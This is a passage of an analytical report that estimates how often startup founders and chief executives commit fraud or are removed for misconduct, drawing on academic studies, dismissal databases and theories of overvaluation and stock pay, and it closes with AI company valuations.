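The rise since 2003 is also hard to interpret. The researchers doubt that stricter enforcement explains it, because detected fraud fell or stayed flat at listed companies and at companies owned by private equity funds. That is reasonable evidence against a general crackdown. But some of the sixfold increase probably reflects the aging of the sample, which contains only startups founded since 2000. In 2003 none of them was more than about three years old, and by 2021 many had become large enough to be worth suing. The news feeds mostly begin in 2017, which could also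 exaggerate the increase, although the rise still appears when news reports and dismissed suits are excluded.

### Companies that have just listed

The fairest test compares venture-backed companies with others just after they go public. Both groups then face wider disclosure and attention from class-action lawyers. A fraud that surfaces soon after listing is also probably related to how the company was run before.

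One study examined 4,094 American stock market listings since 2002. It counted companies that faced a class action covering a period that began within two years of listing, excluding dismissed suits. The rate was 8.6% for venture-backed companies and 3.4% for the others.

Venture-backed companies may also differ from others in industry, size and growth, all of which could affect the risk of a suit. For 1,707 companies with suitable accounts, the researchers compared companies in the same industry and listing year and adjusted for assets and revenue growth. Venture-backed companies were still 4.4 percentage points more likely to be defendants, a gap equal to 54% of the 8.1% average. (The November draft gave 4.8 points and 59%.) The abstract of the February version describes this as "54% more likely", but that percentage is relative to the average for all 1,707 companies, and it must be somewhat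 higher relative to companies without venture money.

The suits vary in strength. Marrone Bio Innovations, which listed in 2013, settled a class action over its accounts for $12 million, and its former chief operating officer was sentenced to two years in prison. GoHealth, an insurance marketplace that listed in 2020, settled a class action for $29.25 million, but neither the SEC nor the Justice Department brought a case. Each company still counts once. About 42% of the class actions in the startup sample include a claim under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for false statements in its listing documents even if nobody meant to deceive.

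Another possible explanation is that the share prices of venture-backed companies swing more, and so attract more suits. Adjusting for size and growth does not rule this out. The researchers also report a test that counts only settlements of at least $3 million, but every figure in its table is identical to the main results. This is probably a copying error, so the results of the stricter test are missing.

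The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the decade after 2012, when founders had gained more power over investors. Their estimates give little support for this, since the gap was 4.5 points for companies that listed from 2002 to 2012 and 4.3 points for those that listed from 2013 to 2023. Only the later figure is statistically significant, but that may be because it is based on 1,206 companies and the earlier one on 501.

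### Who controls the board

To find out what predicts fraud, the researchers tracked 78,852 startups from their founding until each one closed, went public, was sold or began an alleged fraud. Of these startups, 519 allegedly committed fraud. The researchers compared startups in the same industry and year, adjusting for age, valuation, money raised and board size.

Startups were more likely to begin a detected fraud when founders controlled the board, meaning that founders and other executives held more than half the seats, or exactly half while investors held fewer. Founder control added 0.059 percentage points to the yearly likelihood, or about one more detected fraud a year for every 1,700 startups. That increase is 88% of the overall average, which was only 0.067% a year.

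The size of the effect depends on which cases the researchers count. It is about 70% when they leave out dismissed suits and news reports. When they leave out class actions, it is about 47% and not statistically significant by the usual standard. Among newly listed companies, it is 42%. The later revision apparently finds a larger effect, since whatastartup reports in *VC-backed startups commit more fraud* that startups with founder-controlled boards were about twice as likely to commit fraud. In the February version, the makeup of the board is missing for 72.5% of the yearly observations.

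One plausible reason for the link is that a startup's board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the main decisions, so a founder who controls it has less to fear from an investor's questions. Founder control of boards has become more common. Investors controlled 60% of boards after the second funding round in 2003 and 25% in 2013.

A suit filed in Delaware in July 2023 alleged that Ryan Breslow, founder of the payments company Bolt, had borrowed $30 million against company assets, failed to repay it, and removed directors who tried to protect the company. Bolt had once been valued at $11 billion. The parties settled in 2024 on terms that included repayment of the debt, and no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

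*The Paradox of Shared Ownership* (2024), a study of 14 prominent startup frauds, found that owning shares alongside the founder may not be enough to make board members keep watch. Directors with shares lose money if a fraud collapses, but they also gain from a rising valuation while the fraud lasts.

### Investors and founders' payoffs

Each additional investor in a startup is also associated with an 8.4% higher risk of fraud. The risk is another 8.4% higher for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of investors other than independent venture capital firms (such as mutual funds, hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and other companies). It is 22% lower when investors as a group own ten percentage points more of the startup.

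When many investors each hold a small stake, each has less reason to pay for a careful investigation and can hope that another has done one. Aran and Packin (2025), in *Due Diligence Dilemma*, describe how investors rely on one another's checks and how market cycles make this worse. This finding may be relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both taken large sums from other technology companies and from sovereign wealth funds.

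Some investors' contracts give founders a reason to gamble. Suppose investors put $100 million into a startup for half of its shares, with the right to get their money back first if it is sold. In a sale for $150 million, they take $100 million, which leaves $50 million for the founders and other ordinary shareholders. If the contract instead promises investors twice their money first, they take the whole $150 million. In a $1 billion sale, the investors do better by converting to ordinary shares, and the other shareholders get $500 million under either contract. A founder with the second contract therefore has little to lose by lying to preserve the chance of a huge sale. The risk of fraud was 15% higher for every ten percentage points of a startup's money raised on terms like the second contract's, but only 2.7% of funding rounds have such terms.

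Venture capitalists may accept these dangers because they make most of their money from a few enormous successes. *Why have venture capitalists become so founder-friendly?* (2024), an article on research by Brian Broughman and Matthew Wansley, warns that this tolerance could harm society if society relies on investors to police private companies in lightly regulated industries.

### Whether weak oversight causes fraud

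The researchers describe these results as correlations. A founder who plans to deceive investors has a reason to bargain for control of the board, and a founder of a much-admired startup can get that control more easily. Either could produce a link between founder control and fraud even if boards had no effect on fraud.

To account for fixed differences between startups, the researchers also compared each startup with itself over time. The board result remained, and the effect of the number of investors more than tripled. But the data for a startup accused of fraud stop in the year the fraud begins. Startups gain investors as they grow, so they tend to have the most investors in that last year, whether or not the number of investors contributed to the fraud. For class actions, the researchers did not know when the fraud began and used the year of listing. These choices may account for part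 of the larger effect.

Detection is a harder problem. The researchers assume that board control has little direct effect on whether a fraud is exposed, because regulators mostly cannot see a startup's internal contracts. But investors can see these contracts, and many of the cases are private suits. Investors who don't control the board may have to sue a dishonest founder whom they could otherwise have removed quietly. A startup with more investors also has more people who might sue. Founder control and a large number of investors could therefore increase the number of known frauds without increasing the number committed.

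The test on newly listed companies reduces this problem because all of them face the same class-action lawyers. The 42% for founder-controlled boards is therefore better evidence than the 88%, although it is still a correlation.

### Funding booms and AI startups

Startups that raise their first venture money in a boom are more likely to have a fraud detected later. The researchers measured how hot each market was by comparing valuations with money raised, by industry and year. A startup that began in a market one standard deviation hotter had a 27% higher risk of detected fraud. Davis reports in *VC-Backed Startups Commit More Fraud, and Researchers Think They Know Why* that the figure is 19% in the later revision.

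A boom might attract dishonest founders, or it might make investors less careful. To isolate the role of investors, the researchers looked at increases in venture funding that followed heavy fundraising by buyout funds, which buy mature companies. Large institutions such as pension funds often invest in both kinds of fund, so money can flow into venture capital for reasons unrelated to the quality of startups. With this method, the estimated effect was 139%. This supports the view that easy money contributes to fraud, but only if buyout fundraising has no other link to startup fraud. General optimism about the economy could affect both.

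Tim Weiss, who studies fraud by founders, told Davis that the current boom in AI startups is the kind of market that tempts founders to commit fraud. *Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley* (Weiss and Radoynovska, 2026) uses court records to study how founders prosecuted between 2000 and 2023 deceived people. It describes a process of building, performing and protecting a false front.

Prosecutors have already brought cases against AI founders. In April 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. He had raised more than $42 million while claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, but prosecutors allege that contract workers completed them by hand. whatastartup presents these allegations as fact.

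In January 2025 prosecutors charged Alexander Beckman, founder of the AI chatbot company GameOn, and his wife, the lawyer Valerie Lau Beckman, over an alleged scheme that included inflating the company's revenue. Davis lists both among people convicted of fraud.

Two cases are too few to establish a fraud rate for AI startups, and it is too early to count frauds from the current boom. The frauds in the Justice Department cases lasted just over three years on average, so one that began in 2025 might not come to light before 2028.

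### Founders' backgrounds

Founders' backgrounds predicted very little about fraud. Solo founders had an 18% higher risk of fraud, perhaps because they had no co-founder to object, and having founded earlier startups was weakly linked to fraud. Gender and a degree from a top university made no reliable difference, and age had almost no effect.

The measures of control, ownership and contracts together explained 5.6 times as much of the variation in fraud as founders' backgrounds did. In a summary for ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, the researchers concluded that "The problem is not mainly who founders are." That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Control, ownership and contracts explained only 0.016% of the variation and founders' backgrounds 0.003%, so neither helps much in predicting which startups will commit fraud. More importantly, age, gender and education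 do not measure honesty. The researchers did not test whether founders who had lied to colleagues or investors were more likely to do so again, and that kind of evidence would be more useful for judging an AI company leader.

### Starting again after an accusation

An accusation does not seem to end a founder's career. The researchers compared each accused founder with one who had never faced such an accusation. Both had the same gender, industry, time at the current startup and number of earlier startups, and either both or neither had attended a top university. Among the founders who fit these criteria, the researchers chose the one closest in age. In the six years after the first charge or suit, the accused founders started an average of 0.017 more venture-backed companies than their matches, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

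The researchers conclude that the market fails to punish fraud, but other explanations fit the same result. A founder who loses a company after an accusation has time to start another, while the matched founder may still be running the first one. Some of the accused may also have persuaded new investors that they had done nothing wrong. The 93% rate of job loss among executives in enforcement cases does not show that startup founders are punished less, because it counts executives who lost their positions, not those who started new companies.

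Venture capital firms seem to suffer when companies they backed turn out to be fraudulent. Tian, Udell and Yu (2015), in *Disciplining Delegated Monitors*, studied companies that went public between 1995 and 2005 and found that their venture investors had more trouble raising money after a fraud. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, a working paper on startup scams, found that venture capital firms that had been cheated invested less in new startups. A fraud may therefore make it harder for honest founders to raise money from the same investors later.

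## Counting chief executives who deceive their boards or are removed for misconduct

Investors may have no grounds to sue a chief executive who lies to the directors about a private relationship, but directors who find out usually replace the chief executive. Departures forced by the board, whatever the announcement calls them, are therefore a second measure of misconduct. They depend on the judgment of directors rather than that of the lawyers and regulators who bring lawsuits and enforcement actions.

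The two measures overlap. *A changing of the guard* (2005) found that companies that had restated their accounts were nearly twice as likely to change their chief executive as similar companies that had not. The same fraud can therefore appear in both counts, and adding the two rates would count it twice.

Counting departures also misses much misconduct. The board may never learn of it, or may decide that the chief executive is too valuable to lose. Some boards can't remove their leader because a founder controls them. Removals can also be reversed, as when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and he returned within days. Even a lasting removal may look like a retirement to outsiders. But boards sometimes dismiss chief executives for breaking a company rule, such as a ban on relationships with staff, when they have neither broken the law nor deceived anyone.

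### The world's largest companies

Strategy&, PwC's strategy consulting business, tracked chief executive successions at the world's 2,500 largest public companies. *Are CEOs Less Ethical Than in the Past?* (Karlsson, Aguirre and Rivera, 2017) reported that dismissals for ethical lapses made up 3.9% of all successions in 2007–11 and 5.3% in 2012–16. In 2016, 18 of the companies (0.7%) dismissed their chief executives for ethical lapses.

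PwC's *CEO turnover at record high; successors following long serving CEOs struggling* (2019) reports that 39% of the chief executives whose boards forced them out in 2018 left over ethical lapses, up from 26% in 2017. For the first time in the study, ethical lapses accounted for more forced departures than poor financial performance.

The 39% is a share of forced departures, so it can't be compared directly with the 5.3%, which is a share of all successions. Ethical lapses can also become a larger share of forced departures without any change in conduct, if fewer chief executives are forced out for other reasons. Between 2007–11 and 2012–16, forced departures for reasons other than ethics fell from 27.2% of successions to 15.0%. Mainly because of that fall, ethical lapses rose from about 13% of forced departures to 26%, although their share of all successions rose much less.

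A yearly rate is more useful. In 2018, 17.5% of the companies changed their chief executive. If 20% of those changes were forced, as in 2012–16, then

0.175 × 0.20 × 0.39 ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4% of chief executives, which is roughly 34 people. The same calculation for 2017, when turnover was 14.5%, gives about 0.75%. Executives are unlikely to have become twice as dishonest in a year. A likelier explanation is that boards became less tolerant as the MeToo movement drew attention to sexual misconduct at work. Karlsson and colleagues had already attributed the earlier rise to greater scrutiny, and doubted that wrongdoing had increased.

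The 1.4% also overstates personal wrongdoing, because PwC counted removals after improper conduct "by the CEO or other employees". PwC's examples include environmental disasters as well as fraud and bribery. A chief executive who resigned because a subsidiary had paid bribes would count, even if nobody at headquarters knew. PwC did not publish a separate figure for chief executives' own conduct.

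The share of chief executive successions caused by ethical lapses varies by region and company size. In 2012–16, it was 3.3% in the United States and Canada, 5.9% in Western Europe, and 8.8% in Brazil, Russia, India and China combined. Among North American and Western European companies, it was 7.8% for the top quarter by market value and between 2.4% and 3.3% for the rest. With turnover of about 15% a year, about 1.2% of chief executives at the largest companies lost their jobs over ethical lapses each year. The press watches these companies more closely, and they also have more employees who might cause a scandal.

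Karlsson and colleagues also found that ethical lapses accounted for 24% of dismissals among chief executives who chaired their own boards, compared with 17% among those who did not. They took this as a sign that holding both posts raises the risk of misconduct. But chief executives who chair their boards may be harder to dismiss for poor results, which would make ethical lapses a larger share of their dismissals even if such lapses were no more common.

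### American companies

*A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) separates misconduct by the chief executive from other reasons for leaving. The S&P 1500 is an index of large, medium and small American companies. Coders read news reports and company filings on 4,141 departures and sorted them into eight groups.

| Code | Reason for leaving | Departures |
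|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death in office | 48 |
| 2 | Illness | 69 |
| 3 | Dismissal over job performance | 870 |
| 4 | Dismissal over personal conduct, company policy or legal trouble | 153 |
| 5 | Retirement | 2,193 |
| 6 | New opportunity | 117 |
| 7 | Other, such as a merger or the end of an interim term | 649 |
| 8 | Not enough information | 42 |

The 153 dismissals under code 4 make up 3.7% of all departures and 15% of dismissals. They averaged about eight a year, or roughly 0.5% of the 1,500 companies. The yearly count ranged from 2 in 2012 to 15 in 2006, with no upward trend. It was 8 in 2018, the year PwC's figure jumped.

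PwC's own data for the United States and Canada give nearly the same rate, about 0.5% a year, if 3.3% of successions followed ethical lapses and about 14% of companies changed their chief executive each year. The agreement is partly luck, because PwC included scandals caused by other employees.

The true number of dismissals for misconduct is probably higher than 153, because Gentry and colleagues told their coders to treat a departure as voluntary unless they found good evidence otherwise. Earlier researchers had noted that companies often describe a dismissal as voluntary to protect the chief executive's retirement and severance pay.

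Researchers also disagree about which departures were dismissals. Gentry and colleagues compared their data with three datasets from published studies and found correlations between 0.43 and 0.62. One of these datasets classified a chief executive's exit as routine even though police had arrested the executive on a domestic violence charge days earlier. An October 2024 update, *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021), extends the series to earlier and later years.

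The most recent count, exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), covers more companies. It examined 2,705 chief executive departures from the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies, between 2017 and 2025. It classed about a third as forced but linked only 44, or 1.6% of all departures, to allegations of misconduct. Seven of the 44 involved relationships with employees, six disrespectful behavior, four violations of fiduciary duty, one bribery and one private tax fraud. In 14 cases the company mentioned only an unspecified breach of its standards.

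| Source | Companies | Period | Share removed each year | Whose conduct counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsson and colleagues | 2,500 largest in the world | 2016 | 0.7% | Chief executive or other employees |
| PwC | 2,500 largest in the world | 2018 | 1.4% | Chief executive or other employees |
| Gentry and colleagues | S&P 1500 | 2000–2018 | 0.5% | Chief executive |
| exechange | Russell 3000 | 2017–2025 | 0.2% | Chief executive |

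The exechange count peaked at 13 in 2018, and there were 31 cases in the other eight years combined. Boards may have removed fewer people for misconduct after 2018, or companies may have become less willing to give the reason. American rules require listed companies to report a chief executive's departure and its date, but not the reason. About 31% of the announcements in the exechange data gave no reason.

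Other recent figures have the same gap. Fortune (2024) reported a tally of that year's American exits that listed seven over alleged professional misconduct, three over alleged sexual misconduct, and 496 with no reason given. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June CEO exits ease to 138* (2026) reports that 4 of the 138 exits in June 2026 followed allegations of professional misconduct, though most of the 138 organizations were not public companies.

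Directors may be more open in a survey than in a press release. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 3.3% of 150 respondents named ethical concerns among the main reasons for their company's latest change of chief executive. That is only five people, but the share is close to the 3.7% that Gentry and colleagues found. About 11% of Russell 3000 companies change their chief executive each year, according to The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025). If the same 3.3% share applies to them, about 0.4% of companies change their chief executive each year at least partly because of ethical concerns.

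High turnover alone is weak evidence of misconduct. Public companies had a record 446 CEO exits in 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 CEO Turnover Report*. Exits fell to 181 in the first half of 2026, from 248 a year earlier, but that drop doesn't show that executives became more honest.

A removal is a single event, so its yearly rate can be compounded without the correction for duration that fraud requires. A constant rate of 0.5% a year gives a ten-year risk of about 5%, and 1.4% gives about 13%. For an American chief executive, 0.5% is the better estimate of the yearly risk of removal for their own known misconduct, while 1.4% is closer to the risk of losing the job over any serious scandal at a very large company in a year like 2018.

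### Personal and financial scandals

*Sex, drugs, and . . . financial restatements?* (2025) compared 59 personal scandals with more than 300 financial ones at public companies between 1997 and 2020. The personal scandals included inappropriate relationships, drug and alcohol incidents, domestic violence and false credentials, while the financial ones included restatements. Boards were five times as likely to fire a chief executive over personal misconduct as over financial misconduct, according to the University of Florida's *CEOs 5 times more likely to survive fraud than a personal scandal*.

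One of the researchers, Michael Nalick, adds that roughly half of the chief executives in financial scandals kept their jobs (Nalick, in *Personal scandals sink CEOs faster than financial fraud, research shows*). If the other half were all fired, the dismissal rate after personal scandals could not be five times as high, because that would be 250%. The "five times" may be a ratio of odds. In that case, even odds of dismissal after a financial scandal would become 5 to 1 after a personal one, a probability of 83%. Alternatively, some of those who left after financial scandals may not have been fired. Nalick's figures measure how often chief executives leave, not how quickly, despite the word "faster" in his headline.

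Aaron Hill, who led the study, attributes the difference to how easily a chief executive can shift the blame. A chief executive can say that someone else prepared the false accounts, but can't blame anyone else for an affair. Good results also helped chief executives keep their jobs after financial scandals but did little to help them after personal ones.

The comparison does not prove that boards care less about fraud than about personal scandals, because a chief executive whose company restates its accounts may not have known the accounts were wrong. Personal scandals also tend to become public because the board has acted. If directors ignore an affair, outsiders may never hear of it, so dismissals are overrepresented among the known cases.

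Some personal scandals also involve false records. Mark Hurd left Hewlett-Packard in 2010 after a contractor accused him of sexual harassment. The company's investigation found no breach of its harassment policy but found that he had submitted inaccurate expense reports to conceal a personal relationship, according to Nairametrics' *10 global CEOs who lost their jobs over workplace relationships* (2026). A researcher could reasonably class this case as personal misconduct, financial misconduct or deception of the board.

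Daniel Zyung, a management professor, says in Bauer College of Business' *When a CEO Scandal Isn't a Dealbreaker* that boards are also more likely to dismiss a chief executive known for valuing relationships, because a violation seems to contradict that reputation.

The survival rate also allows a rough check on the earlier estimate that new frauds allegedly involving the chief executive begin at 3.8% of large companies a year. If a third of these frauds are discovered and half of the chief executives involved then lose their jobs, boards would remove about 0.6% of chief executives a year for fraud alone. The lower estimate of how often frauds begin, based on SEC cases, implies about 0.3%. Gentry and colleagues found that only 0.5% were removed a year for personal, policy and legal trouble of all kinds, and few of the 44 cases in the exechange data clearly concern fraud.

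Some of the missing executives are probably recorded as retiring or as being dismissed for poor performance, since a financial scandal usually comes with bad results. That could explain much of the difference, but the departure data still fit the lower estimate of fraud better than the higher one.

### How boards come to be deceived

Directors of a large company usually have other jobs and meet several times a year. Between meetings they depend on the chief executive, who helps set the agenda, oversees the papers they read and has a large say in which managers speak to them. A chief executive can therefore often mislead the board by leaving out a fact that would have prompted a question, and seldom needs to tell an outright lie. Most of the managers who know that fact work for the chief executive and would risk their jobs by telling a director.

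McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in November 2019 over a relationship with an employee. The separation agreement treated the dismissal as "without cause", which let him keep a package worth more than $40 million, mostly in shares. According to the SEC (2023), he had not disclosed improper relationships with other employees. The board had investigated before it dismissed him, but it did not know about those relationships when it agreed to his exit terms.

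The company found out in July 2020, after a tip from an employee led to a second investigation. It sued Easterbrook that year, alleging that he had sexual relationships with three more employees and tried to destroy the evidence. Restaurant Dive reports that his lawyer called the information "not new at all". McDonald's recovered the package, by then worth $105 million, in December 2021.

The SEC became involved because McDonald's had given investors an incomplete account of the dismissal. In a January 2023 order, it found that Easterbrook knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that his silence would affect what the company told investors. He agreed to a $400,000 penalty and a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also faulted McDonald's for not disclosing that it had used its discretion in treating the dismissal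 as "without cause". If the company had published nothing about his exit, his deception might have stayed between him and the board.

The directors of Super Retail Group, an Australian company that owns several store chains, heard allegations about their chief executive, Anthony Heraghty, long before they acted. In April 2024 the former chief legal officer and a company secretary said they had been bullied after complaining about his relationship with the head of human resources. The company hired an outside law firm, which found the claims unproven at the time, and a new chair later reopened the inquiry, according to Zee News' *CEO Ousted Over Secret Romance With HR Head*.

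In September 2025 Heraghty gave the board new information about the relationship. The directors concluded that his earlier disclosures were "not satisfactory" and dismissed him, as Hindustan Times' *Australian CEO Anthony Heraghty sacked over relationship disclosure with ex-HR boss* reports. He also lost share incentives worth about A$3.4 million. The company did not say what he had left out, and it did not accuse him of lying in its statement. The two women's case was still before the Federal Court, and the board's conclusion about his disclosures was not a ruling on their claims.

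Sometimes one director knows about a chief executive's misconduct and does not tell the rest of the board. Richard Schulze, the founder of the electronics retailer Best Buy, stepped down as chairman in 2012 after an investigation found that he had known about the chief executive's relationship with an employee and failed to report it. The Conversation's *Nvidia isn’t first company to dump misbehaving CEO* uses this case to argue that directors risk their own positions if they do nothing, and reports that directors leave at an unusually high rate after a chief executive's personal misconduct. The risk of losing their positions gives directors a reason to act, but it could also lead them to keep the misconduct quiet.

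Boards can face intense pressure to keep a successful founder. Jensen Huang, the co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned as chief executive in November 2026. The board's chair cited his personal behavior and "a lack of candor", according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Board Ousted Jensen Huang Over Lies and Abuse, Not the Affair*. No court has tested the board's account. Huang acknowledged serious mistakes in his personal life and said he was willing to return. More than 1,600 employees reportedly signed a petition to reinstate him, and some directors reportedly favored bringing him back.

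A chief executive can also withhold information openly. In April 2026 a Delaware court upheld the removal of the chief executive of Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain. He had resisted the board's requests for information and granted employees about $15 million in bonuses without its knowledge or approval, according to Mondaq's *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance In CEO Removal*. He argued that his strong results left no legitimate reason to remove him, but the court held that directors may act on a breakdown in governance before it harms the company. Unlike the McDonald's board when it agreed to Easterbrook's exit terms, these directors knew that they were missing information.

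## Adjusting for growth pressure, high valuations and stock pay

The estimates so far are averages, and AI companies differ from the average company in two ways that could make misreporting more likely. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1 trillion each because they expect extraordinary growth, and several AI company leaders hold fortunes in their own company's shares.

### How a high share price can lead to fraud

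The economist Michael Jensen gave the best-known account of this danger in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005). He called equity overvalued when the share price is higher than the company's underlying value, and he was concerned with large gaps, such as 100% or 1,000%. By definition, the managers of such a company can't deliver the performance that would justify the price, except by luck.

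At first, nobody inside an overvalued company has a reason to complain. The press admires the chief executive, stock options gain value and raising money is easy. But investors also expect profits to match the price, and analysts' quarterly forecasts become targets. Jensen cites research in which shares of companies that beat the forecasts gained 5.5% more over the quarter than those of companies of similar size, while shares of companies that missed did about 5% worse. A chief executive who tells the board that the price is too high can expect it to threaten to hire someone else who can meet expectations.

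Managers therefore defend the price, usually starting with legal methods. Jensen cites a survey of 401 finance chiefs in which 80% said their company would delay spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target. Almost 40% would book revenue a quarter early if the accounting rules allowed either date. Some companies also grow by using their overpriced shares to buy other companies. Nortel, a maker of telecommunications equipment, bought 19 companies for more than $33 billion between 1997 and 2001 and later wrote most of them off. When these methods are no longer enough, some managers falsify the accounts. Jensen thought fear of the crash, more than optimism, drove otherwise honest managers to do this.

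Suppose a software company made a profit of $100 million last year. Its shares trade at 40 times its profit because investors expect profit to grow by 50% a year, but the business can grow by only 20%. The chief executive meets that expectation by booking some of next year's sales early, which leaves fewer sales to count next year.

| Year | Profit investors expect | Real profit | Profit already booked the year before | Profit to borrow from the next year |
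|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 million | $120 million | $0 | $30 million |
| 2 | $225 million | $144 million | $30 million | $111 million |
| 3 | $338 million | $173 million | $111 million | $276 million |

By the third year, the company has to bring forward more profit from future sales than it really earns. Eventually there are not enough future sales to bring forward, and the chief executive has to invent sales or admit the shortfall.

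In the first year, misreporting can look profitable. The chief executive owns 2% of the company and can sell a quarter of that stake during the year. If she reports honestly, investors pay only 20 times profit, the company is worth $2.4 billion, and she sells her shares for $12 million. If she reports the false profit, the company is worth $6 billion and she gets $30 million, a gain of $18 million. If the fraud comes to light, she has to return that gain. The company's value also drops to $1.4 billion as customers and lenders leave, which takes $15 million off the honest value of her remaining shares, and fines, legal fees and lost pay cost another $40 million. Counting only money, she comes out ahead if the chance of exposure that year is below about 25%:

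18 × (1 − p) = 55 × p, so p ≈ 0.25

The one-in-three chance of detection applies to the whole duration of a fraud, so the chance of exposure in any one year could easily be below 25%. The calculation leaves out prison, conscience and the larger shortfall in the second year. By then, stopping would mean missing the target by $111 million and probably revealing the first year's false sales. A chief executive who would never have started a $111 million fraud may continue one that started at $30 million. She might do so to keep her job even if she owned no shares.

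Jensen explains how fraud could happen at an overvalued company like Enron, which he guessed was worth less than half its peak price, but not how often it happens at such companies. He worked backward from well-known scandals. He also treated false accounts as proof that managers knew the shares were overvalued, which makes the theory hard to test.

One of his own examples, in which he describes no fraud, shows that overvaluation can destroy a company through waste alone. Toby Lenk, chief executive of the online toy seller eToys, held shares worth $850 million after the company's first day of trading in 1999, and told his finance chief, "We're going to live to regret this." eToys built capacity for $500 million of sales, never sold more than $200 million, and filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

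### Fraud in booms

The temptation to lie also depends on how carefully investors check. Povel, Singh and Winton (2007), in *Booms, Busts, and Fraud*, modeled companies seeking money from investors, who can accept a company's public report or pay to investigate further. In bad times investors are suspicious, so a lie is less likely to work. In good times they accept favorable reports more readily, so a weak company can get money by faking one. But in exceptionally good times, even weak companies can raise money honestly. An early version of the paper therefore concluded that the incentive to commit fraud is highest when conditions are "good, but not too good".

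The model may also explain why fraud peaks toward the end of a boom and comes to light in the bust that follows. In the model, making it cheaper for investors to investigate strengthens the link between fraud and good times, probably because investors then check more often when they have doubts but still see little need to check when they feel confident.

Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, tested the idea on the same newly listed companies they used to estimate hidden fraud. Fraud became more likely as investors grew more optimistic about a company's industry, but less likely when optimism was extreme. Both investors' monitoring and executives' short-term pay varied with optimism and helped explain the pattern. Winton said in the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism*, "If investors are really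 optimistic, there's no need to commit fraud". He added that many companies went public around 2000 without any revenue.

This is better evidence than Jensen's, because it covers honest companies as well as dishonest ones. But the data include only one great boom, so the drop in fraud when optimism was extreme may not occur in other booms.

*Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason why frauds come in waves. Regulators concentrate on the companies with the most to gain from continuing a fraud, which lets other companies be more aggressive. As a result, regulation makes frauds cluster more closely in time but doesn't end them.

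### Whether stock pay encourages misreporting

Jensen thought paying executives in stock made the problem worse at an overvalued company. He cited a study by Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson of 100 companies that restated their accounts in 2000 and 2001, and 100 similar companies that did not. Chief executives held in-the-money options (options to buy shares below the current price) worth an average of $30.1 million at the restating companies and $2.3 million at the others.

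The thirteenfold difference is in options, not in the probability of misreporting, and the misreporting could have caused part of it. If an option lets a chief executive buy a share for $10, and false accounts raise the share price from $12 to $20, the option's in-the-money value rises from $2 to $10. Jensen himself wanted to test instead whether companies with more stock pay restated more often, using all companies and not only those that had restated.

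Burns and Kedia (2006) came closer to that test with companies in the S&P 1500. They found more misreporting where the chief executive's options would gain more from a rise in the share price, but no such link for shares, salary or bonuses. They argued that this was because option holders lose less than shareholders if the share price collapses. But in a study of corporate fraud, Johnson, Ryan and Tian (2009) found that incentives from shares that executives were free to sell predicted fraud, while incentives from options did not.

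The answer also depends on what counts as misreporting. Bergstresser and Philippon (2006) studied discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgment, such as how many customers will fail to pay. They calculated how much a chief executive would gain from a 1% rise in the share price, then divided that by the sum of the gain, salary and bonus. Companies where this ratio was higher used accruals more to change their reported profits. In years of high accruals, chief executives also exercised an unusually large number of options and sold more shares. This fits Jensen's theory well, but such accruals can stay within the accounting rules.

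Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006) used a much stricter measure, SEC accusations of accounting fraud. They compared 50 companies accused between 1996 and 2003 with two groups that were not, and found no consistent link between executives' stock incentives and fraud. An early draft had estimated that a substantial increase in the stock-based share of pay raised the probability of fraud by about two-thirds. With only 50 accused companies, the published study can't rule out a moderate effect, and the change between versions is a good reason not to rely on any single estimate.

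Matching can also change the result, because companies that pay heavily in stock differ from others in other ways. Suppose there are 1,000 fast-growing companies, of which 5% misreport, and 1,000 slow-growing ones, of which 1% do. Stock pay has no effect on misreporting in either group, but 80% of the fast-growing companies and 20% of the slow-growing ones use a lot of it. Of the 1,000 companies with a lot of stock pay, 42 misreport, compared with 18 of the 1,000 with little. The rate is more than twice as high in the first group only because more of its companies are fast-growing.

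Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010) compared chief executives whose companies were similar in measurable ways but who had different stock incentives. They found no sign that stronger incentives led to more accounting irregularities, and some evidence of fewer. This is probably the best single test of the average effect of stock pay. It is a weaker test of Jensen's claim about stock pay at overvalued companies, because an average across all companies could hide a harmful effect there.

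A later study by Armstrong, Larcker, Ormazabal and Taylor (2013) helps explain the conflicting results. A large shareholding gives a chief executive a reason to inflate the share price, but also a reason to avoid the risk of a collapse. Options can reward risk, because their holders gain more from a large rise in the share price than they lose from a large fall. The researchers found more misreporting where the chief executive's wealth increased more with share-price volatility. After they accounted for this, the chief executive's gain from a higher share price no longer helped to explain misreporting. If they are right, a founder with a large block of ordinary shares is less worrying than an executive with many options whose exercise price (the price at which the holder can buy shares) is close to the current share price.

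### Valuations and listing plans at the AI companies

Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to around $350 billion that November, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). At the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, it was worth about $1.75 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year.

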